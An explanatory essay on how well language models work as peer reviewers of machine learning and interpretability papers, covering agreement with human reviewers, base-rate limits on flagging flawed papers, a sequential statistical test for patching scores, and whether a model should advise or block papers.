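Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested eight models from different developers on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the models' combined ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. A normal conference panel is about that size, so the eight models together are a decent substitute when only a score is needed.

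They were worse at covering the reasons behind it. Even when Wei and colleagues pooled all eight reviews, 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted were missing. The main measure didn't count problems that only the models raised, so it can't show which group found more.

After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings became more similar but no closer to the humans'. Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to make the final decision from a set of reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of the submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The gap is partly due to the conference having based its decisions on those human reviews. Still, a unanimous vote based on AI reviews was not a near-certain guide to the conference's decision.

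Human decisions are an inconsistent standard for judging model referees. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that 49.5% of the papers one committee accepted in 2014 were not accepted by the other, and 50.6% in 2021. The figure would have been 75% if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers. The committees therefore agreed much more than they would have by chance, but a paper near the threshold could easily have been either accepted or rejected.

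*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) makes the same point with scores. The two committees' average scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.586 after discussion. Under the usual model of measurement error, even a perfect judge of what the committees have in common would correlate with either one at only √0.586 ≈ 0.77. Some of a model's disagreement with human scores may therefore come from noise in those scores.

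Models that make the decision alone can accept far too many papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference. Four accepted nearly all the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The conference's real acceptance rate was below 25%. These are older models, and the cardiology study's AI reviewers recommended rejection 41% of the time, so models aren't always this lenient. But even a model that writes excellent reviews may still need someone else to decide how good a paper must be to get accepted.

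### Why none of this measures causal validity

Suppose a paper claims that a direction in a network stores the answer, but patching that direction works through a dormant path. Two humans and a model review the paper, and all three miss this flaw. Readers prefer the model's review because it is clearer and contains more useful suggestions. Neither human noted the flaw, so the model gets no penalty for omitting it. All three recommend acceptance, so the model also matches the humans' ratings and the final decision.

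Suppose instead that the model notices the dormant path and recommends rejection. Its rating and recommendation no longer match the humans', so it gets no credit for the discovery under Wei and colleagues' main measure. A blinded editor might reward the comment, but only after recognising that it was right. King and Worthington's count of incorrect claims doesn't solve this either, because it covers only the claims in a review, not the valid objections missing from it.

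To compare how well human and model referees judge causal claims, both would have to review the same papers, and someone would need to have properly tested those papers' claims since. Small networks with built-in circuits could supply some of these cases. The comparison would have to measure human referees as carefully as models, since nobody seems to know how often an interpretability expert catches an invalid patching design in an ordinary review.

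### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate referee can be a poor gate if few of the papers it sees are flawed. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a model flags 77% of flawed papers, which is the share of expert-identified failures that Bai and colleagues' evaluator caught, and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, which is an assumption. If $p$ is the share of papers that are flawed, then the share of flagged papers that are flawed is

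$$\frac{0.77\,p}{0.77\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)}$$

| Out of 1,000 papers | If 30% are flawed | If 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 231 of 300 | 38.5 of 50 |
| Sound papers flagged | 140 of 700 | 190 of 950 |
| Share of flagged papers that are flawed | 62% | 17% |
| Share of unflagged papers that are flawed | 11% | 1.5% |

The referee is equally good in both columns, but most of its flags in the second are wrong because there are so many more sound papers to flag by mistake.

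Which column applies depends on what counts as a flaw. If missing error bars or an overly strong verb is enough, far more than 30% of interpretability papers are flawed and nearly every flag would be correct, but nobody would want to reject all those papers. If a paper is flawed only when its main causal claim is false, the share may be much lower, and nobody has measured it.

Both of the model's rates are also uncertain. The 77% is for single checklist items, not whole papers. The 20% false alarm rate is an assumption, but a referee running 23 checks would reach it if each check independently and wrongly flagged just 1% of sound papers, since 1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21%. If 5% of papers are flawed, cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% raises the share of flags that are correct from 17% to 45%.

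The false alarm rate is usually less well tested than the detection rate. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, for example, one author checked the AI panel that decided whether reviews had caught the planted errors, and agreed with 127 of its 132 decisions on one paper. Nobody checked the panel that counted false alarms, although it was less reliable.

If a paper had to be flagged by two referees whose errors were independent, 44% of the flagged papers in the 5% case would be flawed, though the pair would catch only 59% of the flawed papers. Two models are unlikely to achieve this, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A human expert is a better second referee, and can start with the papers the model flagged. At the 2.2 hours per study that Bai and colleagues' experts needed, checking all 1,000 papers would take 2,200 hours, or 44 for each of the 50 flawed ones. Checking only the flagged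 papers would take about 500 hours, or 13 for each flawed paper found if the expert always recognises the flaw. The model's flags would be a terrible basis for rejecting papers, because five out of six are wrong, but they could still save most of an expert's time.

### Replacing part of the judgement with a test

Some of what a referee judges by eye could be calculated instead. Interpretability papers often report an average patching score over a few thousand prompts without error bars, and the researchers may have watched that average while the experiment ran. If they stopped when it looked good, the published number is probably too high. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a statistical test that stays valid however often researchers check the results.

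The researchers first have to state what they are averaging over, meaning which inputs and which interventions. In the notation of the paper, the target is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions and $Y$ a score between 0 and 1. This is an estimand in the sense used earlier, so the test forces authors to fill in the item that interpretability papers most often leave vague.

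The test then works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be some value $m$, start with a capital of 1 and bet a little on each new score being above or below $m$:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t-m)\big)$$

The size of each bet, $\lambda_t$, can depend only on earlier scores. If the true average is $m$, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So once it reaches 20, the researchers can rule out $m$ with 95% confidence, however often they have checked the capital.

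Suppose a circuit's patching score is always 0.97 and we want to rule out an average of 0.90. With a bet of 0.5, each run multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 1.035, so the capital reaches 20 after about 87 runs. Asiaee's results on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small are similar. A circuit of 13 heads recovered an average of 0.972 of the clean behaviour, and after 102 runs the test confirmed that the true average was at least 0.90. An older method that doesn't account for how little the scores vary needed 1,875 runs.

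A model referee or a simple script could run this test, and nobody would need to argue about whether 2,000 prompts are enough. The test can also show whether one method beats another. In an experiment on a small image classifier, two ways of simplifying the network differed by 0.033 in how well they matched the original. The margin of error was 0.067 when calculated the older way, too wide to tell them apart, but 0.016 with the betting method, which was narrow enough.

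Authors who search through many circuits and report the best one also need to correct for that search. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of circuits they tried. A referee would need an accurate count that includes the failures, which is another reason to ask for the logs.

Asiaee is clear that this solves only the estimation problem. In the name-completion results, circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all passed the test at both 0.90 and 0.95, and the 3-head circuit scored slightly higher than the 7-head one. The test gives excellent evidence that restoring any of these sets brings back most of the behaviour on these prompts, but it still can't determine which of them is *the* circuit.

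The choice of intervention matters just as much. In the image classifier, Asiaee swapped internal values between images and checked whether a simplified network still agreed with the original. The best simplification agreed 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but agreement fell to 68.9% when the chance was 50%, and no simplification could then be confirmed at 0.90. Both figures are correct, but for different questions, and someone who understands the claim has to decide which question applies.

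The test also keeps patching scores between 0 and 1, so negative scores count as 0, which can inflate the average. If a patch fully restored the behaviour on 90% of prompts but scored −1 on the rest, the true average would be 0.8, but the test would report 0.9. Asiaee defends clipping by arguing that extreme values often come from pushing the network into unusual states. That may be right, but a referee should ask how many scores were clipped.

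Kadu and colleagues instead measure whether an experiment could have distinguished between two explanations. Their measurement uses the internal states each intervention produced, not the outputs. A referee could therefore see, before seeing any results, that patching one head at a time is weak evidence that the heads act independently. But someone still has to choose which explanations to consider, because any finite set of states is compatible with infinitely many explanations.

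### Reviewing that doesn't stop at publication

A gate checks a paper once, but some problems with a method, such as dormant paths, emerge only after other researchers have relied on it. Lan and colleagues therefore want the interpretability community to keep reviewing papers on a shared platform, alongside ordinary peer review. Researchers would use it to post replications, failed replications, small counterexamples and criticisms, which now tend to get lost in chat servers and social media threads.

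They propose gradually turning useful checks from this platform into written guidelines. Early examples include testing a method on random networks and reporting results on full datasets, including negative results, so that nobody can show only the best cases. The guidelines would set minimum requirements and stay open to revision. They also say that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested it in practice. Precedents include MIAME, which sets out what biologists must report about a microarray experiment, and GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence.

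The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. Researchers have used the name-completion circuit to evaluate automatic circuit-finding methods, so a correction to that circuit could change conclusions in papers that aren't about it. A model could do much of the tedious work of following such links through hundreds of papers. It could also check new papers against the current guidelines. Researchers would learn from the disputed cases which guidelines need rewriting.

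The weak point is participation. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be less useful without an active community, and experts already have too many papers to review. If AI agents posted most of the comments, the experts would have even more to read. Public guidelines also let authors tailor their papers to a model referee, which creates the risks of gaming described earlier.

### Dividing up the work

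The evidence supports giving a model tasks where it can point to something a person can verify quickly, and answering questions by calculation or experiment wherever possible.

| Task | Who or what should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare claims with the tables, code and logs | Model | Current models find many such conflicts, and a person can check each one |
| Rerun the code | Model agent | The new results can be compared with the reported ones |
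| Put error bars on a patching score | Statistical test | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's impression |
| See whether random circuits score as well, or whether an effect uses a dormant path | Experiment | The text alone can't settle it |
| Suggest rival explanations and missing controls | Model and person, separately | Each finds problems that the other misses |
| Choose the metric, prompts and interventions that fit the claim | Authors, with an expert checking | The test can be exact and still answer the wrong question |
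| Decide whether a flaw undermines the main claim | Expert | Models often notice a serious flaw and then underrate it |

The case for the last two rows rests more on models' failures than on proof that people do well. Human coders barely agreed on whether interpretability papers disclosed their assumptions, and graduate students often disagreed about whether a proposed test was any good. An expert can at least explain a decision to the authors, run a further experiment and change a rule that isn't working. The VinUniversity researchers who built PRISM, a benchmark for AI review systems, also recommend leaving the final decision to people. They found humans better at balanced judgement and models better at exhaustive scanning.

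In the fifth row, it is safer for the expert and the model to each write down their objections before seeing the other's. An expert who reads the model's comments first may stop looking for other problems, which would make the two lists more alike.

### Should a model advise or block?

A model that only advises can be very useful to authors before they submit a paper. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the computer scientist James Zou describes AI as an always-available critic that can find gaps in a draft while the authors still have time to fill them. The authors can ignore a suggestion to add an unnecessary control, but if the model suggests patching in the reverse direction and they haven't done that, they can run the experiment right away.

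Models can also advise reviewers. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, a model commented on more than 20,000 reviews, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reports that 27% of the reviewers who received comments updated their reviews. At AAAI-26, 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. A low figure could mean people sensibly ignored minor comments, or that they ignored good ones because the reviews were too long.

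The main argument for letting a model block papers is that advice has no effect if reviewers ignore it, and busy reviewers may. Agents can also produce interpretability studies faster than experts can read them, so if no decisions are automated, many studies may get no real check. Human decisions are also less dependable than people might assume, since two human committees disagree on about half of the papers they accept.

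Although human referees are inconsistent, a model's errors can still do harm. An author rejected by human reviewers can try another venue and get different ones, but if several venues use the same model, they could all reject a sound paper for the same wrong reason. Authors also have far more to gain from gaming a model's verdict than its suggestions.

The earlier calculation gives a rough rule for when blocking makes sense. If letting a flawed paper through does $C_{\text{miss}}$ of harm and blocking a sound one does $C_{\text{block}}$, then blocking every flagged paper is worthwhile only if

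$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{block}}} > \frac{\text{share of flagged papers that are sound}}{\text{share of flagged papers that are flawed}}$$

If 62% of flags are correct, blocking is worthwhile when a missed flaw is more than about 0.6 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. If only 17% are correct, a missed flaw would have to be about five times as harmful. A ratio that high is hard to justify for a workshop paper, which other researchers can criticise after it appears. It is easier to justify if a company plans to rely on the claim to decide whether a model is safe to release.

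The harm from a wrong block also depends on how easily the authors can get it reversed. Permanently rejecting a sound paper because the model thinks "the causal evidence is weak" does a lot of harm, and the authors can't easily prove the model wrong. A temporary hold because the code for a reported ablation is missing does little harm, since the authors can upload the file or point to the line the model overlooked, and an editor can settle any dispute in minutes. The model could also place a hold when code doesn't run or a patching score has no error bars. If it objects to the causal argument itself, it could send the paper to an expert with the objection and the experiment that would test it.
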